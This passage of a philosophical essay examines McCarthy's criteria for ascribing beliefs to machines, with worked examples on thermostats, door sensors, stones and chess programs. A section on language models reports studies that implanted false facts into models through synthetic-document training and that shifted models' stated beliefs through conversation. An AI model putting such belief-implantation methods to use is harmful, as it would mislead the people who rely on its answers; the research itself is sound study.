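An observer who works upwards from a base still has to decide which consequences to include. Schwitzgebel gives the example of the rule that a number is divisible by 3 if and only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But until they do the sum, most people are only disposed to believe this and don't yet believe it. McCarthy's wording, "sufficiently 'obvious' consequences", leaves this decision to the observer.

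The blog post *zebras dont wear overcoats* (2015) recounts Dennett's 1977 argument that most people believe that zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild, though this is so obvious that they have never thought about it. Such a belief tests the economy criterion because it seems to explain nothing a person does. An observer who has to account only for what people actually do should drop it, along with nearly every belief like it. But if he must also account for what they would do, he has to predict that they would answer "no" if asked whether zebras wear overcoats, and would stare at one that did. He can derive these predictions from a base of beliefs that includes "Wild animals don't wear clothes" and "Zebras are wild animals".

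This also settles how to apply the inclusion test to implicit beliefs. If the observer compares a bare base with the same base plus "Zebras don't wear overcoats", the added belief looks redundant and criterion 2.7 conflicts with criterion 2.1. If he first adds the obvious consequences to both, the two sets are the same and he has no reason to prefer either. Adding a belief about Waterloo to one base would still make that set larger, unless the belief followed from the base.

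Counting becomes harder still if beliefs do not come in separate sentences. Some philosophers think that the mind represents the world more like a map does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of moving a mountain farther north on a map, which also changes its distance from the north coast and the direction from it to an oasis. A map of ten towns fixes 45 distances between pairs of towns, but 20 numbers, two co-ordinates for each town, are enough to draw it. There is no good reason to say that someone with this map in mind has 45 beliefs rather than 20, or one.

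### Counting in another language

The number of beliefs also depends on which words the observer has. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this kind of problem famous with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. We could similarly call a room "coldhot" if it is cold by day or hot by night, and "hotcold" if it is hot by day or cold by night.

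Now take two heaters, each with a clock. An ordinary heater comes on when the room is cold. The other has a wiring fault that swaps its contacts at night, so it comes on when the room is cold by day or hot by night. To predict whether they are on, ignoring changes in the clocks themselves, an observer needs these beliefs in each state:

| | In ordinary English | With "coldhot" and "hotcold" |
|---|---|---|
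| Ordinary heater | One, about temperature | Two, about the time and whether the room is coldhot |
| Faulty heater | Two, about temperature and the time | One, about whether the room is coldhot |

In English, the ordinary heater has fewer beliefs. In the other language, the faulty one does.

Whether a word's definition mentions the time of day depends on the language we start from. The English definition of "coldhot" does, which makes the word seem artificial. But someone who had grown up with "coldhot" and "hotcold" would have to define "cold" as "coldhot by day or hotcold by night", and could call "cold" artificial for the same reason. English is more convenient for us, and McCarthy lets the observer choose the language for convenience, so the number of beliefs partly reflects what the observer finds convenient.

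McCarthy recognised a similar problem with circumscription. One can describe a stack of blocks by saying which block is directly on which, which is somewhere above which, or what each block's height and horizontal position are. The conclusions circumscription allows depend on which description one chooses. McCarthy compares this to choosing a co-ordinate system in physics or geography, and suggests choosing the predicates that make circumscription most useful.

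Inclusion avoids the problem in one special case, when each language can express everything the other can and the observer adds every logical consequence to each set of beliefs. If one set then contains another in English, its translation will contain the other's translation too. But the observer must then ascribe all the logical consequences of a belief, however hard they are to find, and Jago's logic student shows what is wrong with that. If the observer adds only obvious consequences, the choice of words matters again, because what is obvious in one language may not be obvious in another.

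### Description length

The third way to compare ascriptions is by description length. The observer writes down the beliefs, goals and rule of choice in some fixed code, adds a correction for each action they fail to predict, and counts the total bits. The best ascription is the one with the fewest bits.

A hypothetical machine can encounter 64 situations and has four possible actions. One observer ascribes no beliefs to it and lists its action in each situation. Specifying one of four actions takes 2 bits, so the full table needs 64 × 2 = 128 bits.

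Another observer finds some beliefs, a goal and a rule of choice that he can state in 40 bits and that predict most of the machine's actions. Each exception costs him 8 more bits, 6 to identify one of the 64 situations and 2 to give the action. With k exceptions his description costs 40 + 8k bits, leaving aside the few he needs to say how many exceptions there are:

| Exceptions | Beliefs, goal, rule and corrections | Table |
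|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 bits | 128 bits |
| 5 | 80 bits | 128 bits |
| 11 | 128 bits | 128 bits |
| 12 | 136 bits | 128 bits |

The two break even at 11 exceptions, when the ascription correctly predicts 53 of the 64 actions. With more exceptions, the observer would do better to use the table.

The observer can also use description length to decide whether to include a particular belief. Suppose each belief adds 12 bits to the description and each exception adds 8. A belief about Waterloo removes no exceptions, so it only makes the description longer. A belief that removes two exceptions shortens the description by 4 bits overall, so the observer should include it. A belief that removes only one lengthens it by 4 bits, so he should leave it out and accept the error. McCarthy's formula would not lead him to drop this last belief, because it requires the smaller ascription to account for everything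 that the larger one does.

The same arithmetic can compare the two thermostats. If the setting-and-reading version takes 24 more bits to state, it has to remove more than three exceptions to be worth using. A thermostat that works properly may have no exceptions to remove. But if the thermometer sometimes sticks, the observer may need to ascribe a belief about the reading to explain why the thermostat turns on the heat in a warm room.

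Measuring description length also avoids some of the problems with counting beliefs. Joining two sentences with "and" no longer reduces the total, because the observer still has to write out both. Cynthia's endless beliefs about her fridge can be described briefly, because the observer can state how many bottles she thinks are in it and add a general rule for drawing consequences.

Measuring length doesn't remove the dependence on language. The 40-bit figure is for a code with short expressions for the things the beliefs are about. If a second code instead has a word for "coldhot" but none for "cold", the observer must first define "cold". If the definition takes 30 bits, the description starts at 70 bits and is shorter than the table only if there are at most 7 exceptions. With 8 to 10 exceptions, the observer would prefer the beliefs in the first code and the table in the second.

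The effect shrinks as the machine's behaviour becomes more extensive. With 4,096 situations, the table takes 8,192 bits and each exception takes 14. The ascription can have up to 582 exceptions and still be shorter than the table, or 580 if the observer has to define "cold". The definition adds to the length only once, however much behaviour he describes. For machines as simple as thermostats, though, the length of a definition can easily determine whether the ascription is shorter than the table. The observer has also chosen how to divide the machine's circumstances into situations, and a different division would change the length of the table.

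### Believing a rule and using it

The 40 bits cover the beliefs, the goal and the rule of choice together, so the observer can't use description length to decide what belongs to each. Suppose a chess program gives a low score to any position in which its king is exposed. The observer can shorten his description of its play with the sentence "An exposed king is dangerous". He could ascribe this to the program as a belief it has in every state, or he could make it part of the program's rule of choice. The description would be about the same length either way.

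An observer could put any belief that never changes into the thermostat's rule of choice instead of ascribing it as a belief. Inclusion and counting both favour doing so, because it leaves fewer beliefs. He couldn't do this with "The room is too cold", because he can't work out from a fixed rule which state the thermostat is in.

McCarthy's remarks on chess programs support keeping such rules separate from beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett holds that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine could have beliefs, such as that its opponent won't sacrifice a rook for a pawn. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy takes the view that Dennett credits the programs he discusses with too much. Nearly all their beliefs are about particular positions and hardly any are about chess in general, which McCarthy thinks explains many of their weaknesses.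 His example is a player who notices that Black has a backward pawn, which neighbouring pawns can no longer defend, and that White may be able to cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. No program in 1979 could represent this thought. To do so, a program would need rules for deriving it in the appropriate positions and using it to guide the search for a move.

McCarthy makes the same distinction for logic. Many programs of the time could use modus ponens, the rule for inferring q from p and "if p then q". To believe the rule, he says, a program would need a language that could express sentences about sentences, and some way to reason about its own ability to use new facts. The programs he had in mind had no such ability. A program also couldn't need to believe every rule before using it, because applying that belief would take another rule, which it would have to believe first,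 and so on without end.

McCarthy's distinction gives the observer a reason to ascribe a general belief in some cases but not others. If the chess program uses "An exposed king is dangerous" only to give low scores to certain positions, a rule of choice accounts for its play and the belief is redundant. If it can also use the sentence to plan against an opponent whose king is exposed, or stop relying on it when the rules of the game change, the scoring rule alone doesn't account for its behavior.

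## Stable beliefs: why less change is better

McCarthy gives two different criteria for stability. Under criterion 2.2, a machine's beliefs should change for good reasons and not too rapidly. Under criterion 2.7, an ascription is better if the beliefs it ascribes change less from state to state.

An ascription can do well by one criterion and badly by the other. A thermostat in a draughty room might switch between "The room is too cold" and "The room is OK" every few seconds. Its beliefs change rapidly, but it has only two sets of them. A machine that passed through a thousand states in a year, with a different belief in each, would change its beliefs slowly but have a thousand sets of them. Criterion 2.2 also counts against a single change of belief that happens for no reason, such as when a thermostat suddenly believes that someone has moved its dial, though nobody has touched it.

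### The ascription that copies the state

Suppose a machine has 60 numbered states. An observer could ascribe one belief to it in each state, so that in state 17, for example, it believes "I am in state 17". The observer could then add the goal of following a table, and a rule of choice that lists the output and the next state for each number. Everything the machine does would follow from these beliefs, the goal and the rule.

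This ascription is hard to object to on other grounds. The machine has only one belief at a time, like McCarthy's thermostat. No belief is redundant, since an observer can use each one to predict what the machine will do next. The inclusion test can't rank the ascription against an ordinary one, because the two have no sentences in common. The ascription also distinguishes the machine's present state from every other state, as McCarthy wants. Counting all 60 possible beliefs would favour an alternative with as few as the thermostat has, but an ordinary ascription for a complicated machine might have 60 too.

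The problem is that the belief changes whenever the state does. The ascription is only the machine's state table with the words "I am in" before each number. McCarthy ascribes beliefs partly because people usually can't observe a program's state directly. But to discover that this machine believes it is in state 17, an observer would have to discover that it is in state 17. The ascription doesn't help him, because he would then look up the same table he would have used without it.

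A stable belief groups many states together, so the observer can use it without knowing exactly which state the machine is in. McCarthy (1983), in *Ascriptionism*, gives the example of a child who says, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand." The child's ascription is more stable than his opinion of how the dog came to believe this or his prediction of what the dog will do. The same belief fits whether Fido saw the bone or smelled it, and whether he paws at the hand or just stares at it. According to McCarthy, the ascription is more stable because the belief covers more of the child's experience than either his memory of how the situation arose or his ability to predict what comes next.

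An ascription can also be too stable. If the machine's ascribed beliefs were the same in every state, an observer could not use them to distinguish one state from another.

### A door sensor

For example, a sensor might check a door once a second for 60 checks, with 59 transitions between them. The door is closed for the first 20 checks and open for the other 40. The sensor keeps a light on while the door is open. It also has a counter that starts at zero and restarts whenever the door moves, but nothing uses the counter yet.

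One observer ascribes the belief "The door is closed" for the first 20 checks and "The door is open" for the rest, so the ascribed belief changes once. Another ascribes "The door has been closed for n seconds", with n going from 0 to 19, and then "The door has been open for n seconds", with n going from 0 to 39. This belief changes at all 59 transitions. Both ascriptions explain the light, so an observer should prefer the one that changes once.

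The counter complicates this conclusion. The second observer can ascribe 60 different beliefs only because the counter puts the sensor in a new state every second. But the belief "The door is open" is the same whether the counter is at 3 or 30. To explain every state change from present beliefs alone, an observer has to ascribe a different belief for every reading, which again amounts to copying the state.

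Preferring stable beliefs is therefore useful only if the observer may use past beliefs or, as criterion 2.4 allows, leave some state changes to the mechanism.

Now connect the counter to an alarm that sounds once the door has been open for ten seconds. The sensor first finds the door open at check 21, so the alarm starts at check 31. The sensor believes "The door is open" at both check 30 and check 31, but its output differs, so this belief can't account for the alarm. The observer could add beliefs in several ways:

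| Ascribed beliefs | Transitions with a change | Do they account for the alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| "The door is closed" or "The door is open" | 1 | No |
| The same, plus "The door has been open too long" from check 31 | 2 | Yes, but not for when the added belief arises |
| "The door is closed" or "The door has been open for n seconds", counting up to "ten or more" | 11 | Yes |
| "The door has been closed for n seconds" or "The door has been open for n seconds", without a limit | 59 | Yes |

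The belief that the door has been open too long explains why the alarm is sounding. But nothing happens to the door at check 31, so the observer can't explain why the sensor acquires this belief then and not five seconds earlier. To derive the change from the sensor's present beliefs, he needs to ascribe a belief that changes every second while the door is open, until the count reaches ten. The economy criterion allows these changes because the more stable ascriptions explain less. It favors stopping the count at ten over continuing to 39, since the alarm works the same way however long the door stays open after the first ten seconds.

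### Dates and clocks

The observer could also describe the sensor's beliefs using clock times. Suppose the checks run from 12:00:01 to 12:01:00. At check 21 the sensor comes to believe "The door opened at 12:00:21", and it keeps this belief for the rest of the minute. It also has a belief about the current time, such as "It is now 12:00:31". The two times are ten seconds apart, so the alarm sounds.

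With one door, this doesn't help, because the dated belief changes once and the clock belief changes 59 times, for 60 changes instead of 59. But suppose the sensor watches 100 doors, each of which opens once during the minute. If it has a separate belief about how long each door has been open or closed, there are 100 × 59 = 5,900 changes. With dated beliefs, there are 100 changes for the doors and 59 for the clock, or 159.

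The stability of the beliefs, like their number, therefore depends on how the observer phrases them. It also depends on what he counts. If he counts only the transitions at which at least one belief changes, the count is 59 for both versions, however many doors there are. McCarthy doesn't specify which measure to use.

The observer can't always eliminate the clock belief. "The alarm should sound at 12:00:31" is true for the whole minute, so the sensor could believe it throughout and never sound the alarm, unless it also had a way to know when 12:00:31 had arrived. "It is now 12:00:31" is an indexical belief, meaning that its truth depends on who believes it, when or where. If a machine's actions depend on the time, some belief has to change, but the observer can confine the change to one indexical belief. "I am in state 17" is indexical too, but the clock belief works together with stable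 beliefs about the doors, while the state-copying ascription has no stable beliefs.

### Minimal change

Belief revision theory, which studies how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something, has a similar preference for keeping old beliefs where possible, called minimal change. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed the most influential approach in 1985. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) explains that their approach is a set of postulates that any rational method of revision should satisfy, rather than a specific method. The postulates imply that if new information is consistent with an agent's beliefs, the agent keeps all those beliefs and adds the new information and its consequences.

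For example, a caretaker who believes that a door is closed and learns that the hall light is on should still believe that the door is closed. The right response is less clear if the news contradicts her beliefs. Suppose she also believes that the alarm is silent whenever the door is closed, and then she hears the alarm. She has to give up either this rule or her belief about the door, but the postulates alone don't determine which.

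Keeping all one's old beliefs can be a mistake even when the news is consistent with them. Friedman and Halpern argue in *Belief Revision* that supposedly uncontroversial postulates are unreasonable if an agent has beliefs about its own beliefs. Suppose the caretaker believes that she doesn't know whether the light is on, and then learns that it is. The light could have been on without her knowing it, so the news is consistent with her old belief. But she should stop believing that she doesn't know. McCarthy's criterion 2.6 allows observers to ascribe introspective beliefs like this one, so they should expect some beliefs to change even when the news doesn't contradict them.

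Unlike minimal change, which is a rule for the believer, the economy criterion is a rule for the observer. A program that loses everything in its memory when it restarts isn't revising its beliefs minimally. The observer should still say that it has lost them, because otherwise he couldn't explain why it asks for the same information again.

### Reconstructing one initial state

Belief revision theory traditionally takes a first-person view and deals with what an agent should believe. In *A Method for Reasoning about other Agents' Beliefs from Observations*, Nittka (2008) instead examines what another agent does believe as it receives a series of messages.

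Booth and Nittka, in *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations*, describe their approach as reverse engineering. The observer has a record of the messages an agent received and what it believed afterwards. He assumes that the agent revises its beliefs by a particular method, and looks for an initial epistemic state from which this method would have produced the recorded beliefs. An epistemic state includes the agent's beliefs and also determines how the agent would revise them. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* emphasises that the beliefs alone do not determine this, so two agents with the same beliefs can respond differently to the same news.

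For a simple illustration, suppose that an agent keeps all its information in a list. To work out what it believes, it starts with the latest sentence and goes backwards, accepting each sentence that doesn't contradict those it has already accepted. An observer watches it receive two messages:

| Message | What the agent believes afterwards |
|---|---|
| "The door is open" | The door is open and the alarm is on |
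| "The alarm is off" | The door is open and the alarm is off |

The observer can explain both rows by supposing that the list began with "If the door is open, the alarm is on". After the first message, the agent combines this conditional with the news about the door and concludes that the alarm is on. After the second, it accepts both messages and rejects the older conditional, which contradicts them.

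The list might instead have begun with "The alarm is on", which fits the same record. Nittka and Booth (2007) note that there are usually many possible explanations, and that part of the task is to choose a good one. Booth and Nittka's *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs* adds to the record what the agent did not believe, which helps with this choice. If the agent didn't believe the alarm was on before it heard about the door, the observer can rule out the list that began with "The alarm is on".

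This method satisfies both of McCarthy's requests for stability. The observer ascribes one initial state, which he never has to alter, and the messages provide reasons for the later changes. If he instead ascribed a new set of beliefs after every message, he could account for the same record but would have no basis for predicting what the agent will believe after the next one.

### Language models whose answers shift

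A language model may answer the same question differently if someone rewords it or puts other text before it. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same during a conversation. Its activations, the numbers it computes from the text so far, change with every word. An observer can say that the model's belief has changed, or that the belief is stable and something else has changed the answer. (He may also wonder whether the belief belongs to the model or to a character it is playing.)

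The economy criterion doesn't automatically favour the stable belief. Criterion 2.5 normally counts the new answer as a belief too, so an observer who keeps the old belief fixed has to add a goal or another belief to explain the answer.

Adding a single belief can explain a large change in a model's answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. It is much more economical to say that the model believes the user wants reversed answers than to say that it changed its mind about almost everything.

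Another useful check is whether the old answer comes back under pressure. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the right figure is 350°F). They tried persuasive prompts, direct edits to the model's weights, and further training on 40,000 artificial documents written as if the false fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then told the model that its training had included something false and to answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns.

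The prompted models often abandoned the false fact when challenged, although they had earlier used it in practical tasks. The simplest explanation is that they had believed the truth all along and had gone along with the prompt. The models trained on artificial documents mostly held to the false fact when challenged, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it. For them, a better explanation is that training changed their belief and the new belief remained stable.

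Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and neither description fits it. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when they asked it to criticise a text stating that law. The observer could say that the model's belief changed with the task, or that it had two conflicting beliefs and used a different one in each task. The beliefs are more stable under the second option, but there are more of them and they are inconsistent, which criterion 2.3 counts against.

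One might hope to settle such cases by finding the stable belief in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a classifier to Gemma's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. They included opposite-day examples, so that the classifier would track truth even when the model was giving reversed answers. They then replayed conversations in which a model discussed its own consciousness or made claims about the spiritual power of chakras. Gemma's accuracy changed mainly on the topic of the conversation:

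| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The classifier likewise continued to work for general facts, but on the topic of each conversation it came to rate the false answers as more factual than the true ones. An observer therefore couldn't use these activations as evidence that Gemma still believed what it had believed at the start.

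Lampinen and colleagues nevertheless prefer to say that the model was playing a role. When they gave it a script in which two models argued about whether they were conscious, the classifier's results swung back and forth with the speaker. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. Saying that Gemma changed its role at every turn involves as much change as saying that it changed its mind. But an observer can tell from the script which role to expect, and one role explains the answers to all the questions on the topic. The evidence is limited, since the researchers tested few conversations and did not show that these activations cause the model's answers.

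Playing a role is a less convincing explanation if the model's actions change as well as its statements. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. They also set tasks in which the model's choice of action implied a view. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated views and 40.6% of its choices. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated views and 40.0% of its choices. In a separate test on political questions, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated views after reading long texts.

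If GPT-5 had changed only its statements, an observer could have ascribed to it a stable belief and a wish to agree with its opponent. But its choices changed too, so the observer would also have to suppose that this wish still guided it after the debate. It may be simpler to say that its beliefs changed. Criterion 2.2 allows this, because the debate gave the model arguments for the other side. Claude's results are harder to explain with a single change of belief, because its actions changed more often than its statements.

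Models can also change their answers when the context gives them no reason to. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then asked again after showing the models 100 statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. Statements about places from well-known fiction had less effect, with a median of 27%.

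Nothing about Norminsk is a reason to doubt that Surat is in India, so criterion 2.2 counts against saying that the models changed their minds. Dies and colleagues also ran a version of the test on the models' activations. They retrained a classifier with the invented statements labelled as true, and checked whether it still accepted the real ones. For cities, the median rate at which it stopped accepting them was below 2%. This shows that the classifier was stable, but not that the models have stable beliefs that they express unreliably. The researchers didn't show the models the list before each question in this version, and reading it might have changed the activations.

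Saying that a system holds a stable belief but expresses it unreliably explains little unless the observer can predict which answers will change. A stable belief that leaves half the answers unexplained accounts for less than a changing belief that fits them all, so McCarthy's criterion doesn't favour the stable one.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a measure that might help. They ask whether a model would still believe a statement P if it took another statement x as given, for every x that it doesn't already disbelieve. The stability of P is the fraction of these statements that leave its probability above a threshold t:

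γ(P) = (number of statements x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x).

For example, a model may believe "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" without having ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden", which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. The researchers estimated the probabilities of such statements from the activations of 12 models and paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. They then challenged the models' answers three times. The less stable beliefs changed more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of them, so the measure is still a weak guide to which answers will change.

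The researchers warn against treating a high score as a goal, because a model that held to a false belief against all the evidence would be stable but unreliable. McCarthy's preference for stability is compatible with this warning. If a machine changes its mind whenever it receives good evidence, an observer has to ascribe changing beliefs to it to explain what it does.

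## Why stones get no beliefs, and thermostats may get some

McCarthy claims in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that his economy formula ensures we will prefer to assign no beliefs to a stone that doesn't change and doesn't behave. The argument has four steps:

1. An inert stone has no outputs, and its state never changes.
2. The empty ascription therefore accounts for all the outputs and state changes that any other ascription does, since there are none.
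3. Every other ascription contains the empty one and adds at least one belief.
4. If one ascription contains another but accounts for nothing more, the smaller one is better. The empty ascription is therefore better than any other.

Step 2 doesn't rely on a physical explanation of the stone, because the stone has no behaviour to derive, even for an observer who has to derive all behaviour from beliefs, goals and a rule of choice.

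Parsimony is only a reason to prefer ascribing no beliefs to a stone. McCarthy's test for individual beliefs supports the stronger conclusion that the stone has none. Under this test, a system believes p only if every reasonably good belief predicate includes p. The empty predicate, which ascribes no beliefs, is reasonably good for the stone, so the stone believes nothing, even if other predicates are also good.

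Steps 3 and 4 also apply to very active things. If ascribing beliefs to a volcano explains none of its eruptions, the formula favours ascribing no beliefs to it.

### Dennett's lectern

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, considers the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett says that if this makes the lectern a believer, then anything is.

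Of McCarthy's criteria, only the preference for fewer beliefs counts against this ascription. The belief is consistent and never changes, so it is completely stable. The lectern does exactly what it believes will achieve its goal, and it asserts nothing that could contradict the belief. An observer who wanted the lectern to believe the obvious consequences of its belief could add "I am not in the provinces".

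The lectern's goal must be removed too, or the lectern would still want to stay at the centre of the world with no belief about where it is. Criterion 2.4 treats goals as beliefs, so the formula removes the goal along with the belief.

Dennett rejects the ascription for a different reason. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose a belief and a desire to fit, so the ascription doesn't help us predict anything new. With people, animals and computers, ascribing beliefs is often the only practical way to predict their behavior. Dennett compares an ascription with what the observer could predict without it, while McCarthy's formula compares it with a smaller ascription.

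But Dennett also treats staying put as something the lectern does, which causes a problem for step 1. If staying put is an output, the empty ascription doesn't account for it, because no action follows from having no beliefs or goals. The larger ascription then explains something the empty one doesn't, so the formula no longer removes the larger one.

To save the argument, we need a reason not to count the lectern's inaction as an output. A thermostat's inaction should count, because saying that it believes the room is OK explains why it is not calling for heat now, although it was an hour ago. The lectern does nothing in any state. A reasonable rule is to count doing nothing as an output only for a system that would do something in some other state. Under this rule, a smoke alarm that has never sounded still differs from a stone, because a belief predicate also covers states that the alarm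 has not yet entered.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how little it takes to be rational in the way the lectern is. They describe a system by its policy, which specifies what it would do after every possible sequence of inputs, with probabilities if it behaves randomly. An interpretation pairs an environment the system might believe it is in with an event that would count as success there. The environment need not resemble the real one. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once.

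Every system has a permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if we interpret a system as believing that it will succeed whatever it does, anything it does is rational.

Requiring that a system's behaviour be the only rational choice, given the beliefs and goal ascribed to it, still excludes few systems. For any deterministic system, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment in which the system loses all chance of success if it ever departs from its actual policy. We could then say that a clock that strikes only at noon believes it will fail forever if it misses noon or strikes at any other time. The requirement does exclude systems that behave randomly. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is the best available, each policy in it is just as good, so the mixture is not the only rational choice.

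The lectern is an extreme case because it can do only one thing, so its only possible policy is the best one in every environment. An observer could ascribe any beliefs and any goal to it, such as guarding treasure or winning at hide-and-seek, and its behavior would still count as rational.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank the permissible interpretations. They suspect that explaining a system by its belief that it must act exactly as it does would rarely, if ever, help. The economy criterion can rank the interpretations of the lectern, since the empty ascription is smaller than all the others. For the clock, which does strike, description length is more useful than inclusion. To state what the clock believes it must do, the observer has to describe everything it does, so he might as well give that description and leave out the belief.

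### A stone that warms in the sun

McCarthy limits his claim to stones that don't change and don't behave, but real stones change. Suppose the sun warms a stone, and an observer says the stone believes "It is sunny" when it is warm and "It is not sunny" when it is cool. The stone's change of state is then a change of belief, and the new belief comes from something like observation, which is preferable under criterion 2.2. The empty ascription leaves the change unexplained, so the formula doesn't favour it.

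Ascribing the belief "It is sunny" to a warm stone is more than another way of saying that the stone is warm, because the belief can be false. A stone next to a campfire would be mistaken about the sun, just as a thermostat can be mistaken about the room. If the ascribed belief were "I am warm", it could never be false, and ascribing it would add nothing to saying that the stone is warm.

Another objection is that the stone does nothing with its belief, whereas a thermostat that believes the room is too cold calls for heat. But a warm stone heats the air around it, which a cool one doesn't. An observer could ascribe to it the goal "The air should be as warm as I am". The stone acts to achieve this goal and stops when the air reaches its own temperature.

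Criterion 2.4 offers a way to avoid ascribing beliefs to the stone, because it requires the observer to treat state changes as changes of belief only in so far as this is reasonable. McCarthy doesn't explain when it is reasonable, but he thinks we need to ascribe mental qualities to a machine to express reasonably briefly what we know about it. "The stone is warmer than the air" is shorter than the story about the sun and the stone's goal, and someone who knows some physics can use it to predict how fast the stone will cool. This is a good reason not to ascribe beliefs to the stone. However, it depends on comparing an ascription of beliefs with a physical description, and criterion 2.7 compares ascriptions only with each other.

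### Mapping a stone onto a thermostat

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, an automaton might alternate between two states, "too cold" and "OK". A stone's surroundings affect it constantly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we call its states in six successive minutes s1 to s6, and define "too cold" as being in s1, s3 or s5 and "OK" as being in s2, s4 or s6, then the stone alternates between the two just as the automaton does.

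We could use the same method to map the stone onto the sequence of internal states of a chess program during a game. Putnam accepted that an object must have the right inputs and outputs to implement an automaton that has them. A stone doesn't send messages to a furnace, so it isn't a thermostat. But any object that did send the right messages would implement every automaton with those inputs and outputs, so its internal organisation wouldn't further limit the mental states we could ascribe to it.

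David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's mapping covers only what the stone actually did. An automaton's rule also determines what it would do from each of its states, however it got there. If a cloud had covered the sun in the third minute, the stone would have entered a physical state that the mapping doesn't classify as "too cold" or "OK", so nothing guarantees that its next state would have followed the automaton's rule.

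Chalmers conceded that requiring the right counterfactual behaviour isn't always enough. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings could meet this requirement for any automaton without inputs. He therefore proposed using automata that take inputs and have states made up of several separate components. An object that implements one must have a separate part for each component, and these parts must affect each other in the right ways. Ordinary stones don't meet this condition for automata of any complexity.

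McCarthy's account already requires a belief predicate to cover every state of the machine, including those it would be in under other conditions. Putnam's definition fails this requirement because it covers only six states.

Counterfactuals don't exclude every unwanted ascription, though. McGregor and colleagues use policies that already specify what a system would do after any sequence of inputs, and every system still has a permissible interpretation. The belief "It is sunny" also passes the test, because if a cloud had covered the sun for long enough, the stone would have cooled and the observer would have ascribed the opposite belief. The observer has to compare this belief with the physical description of the stone to reject it.

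### Letting a physical description compete

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to make this comparison by describing the same system both as a device and as an agent. A device description gives the system's outputs directly as a function of its past inputs and outputs. An agent description gives a goal, expressed as a utility function, and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for achieving it.

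Dennett's three examples are a falling stone, a thermostat and a computer that plays a game. Saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newtonian physics does. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "Make sure the temperature is close to the setting". AlphaGo is one example of a game-playing computer. Its policy network chooses moves in go by reacting to the position on the board. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of numbers, but it is easy to say that it wants to win.

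To calculate which description is better, the observer finds the probability of the system's outputs under each device description and takes a weighted average, M_d. He does the same for agent descriptions to get M_g. If he considers agents and devices equally likely at the start, then Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The weights can favor simpler descriptions. For example, the Solomonoff prior gives a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

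A drawback of this prior is that a computer program made up of a general planner and a goal is also a device, since it turns inputs into outputs. One can therefore redescribe any agent as a device by including the planner in the description. If the planner took 1,000 bits, the best device description would be at most about 1,000 bits worse than the agent description, however long one watched the system.

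Orseau and colleagues also consider a speed prior, which penalises descriptions that take a long time to compute, including descriptions of devices that contain a planner. But if the planning in agent descriptions is not penalised, almost everything may look like an agent. The researchers suggest compensating by counting the length of a goal twice, so that a goal of length ℓ has weight 2^−2ℓ. An observer who made a different adjustment could reach a different verdict on a borderline case like the thermostat.

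The test case for the method is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description specifies each move based on the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. These have 24 combinations, each of which can be assigned any of four moves, so there are about 280 trillion deterministic rules. An agent description specifies one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. Both kinds of description allow for some deviations.

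The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the two averages gave to the triangle's moves, so lower scores are better:

| The triangle's path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
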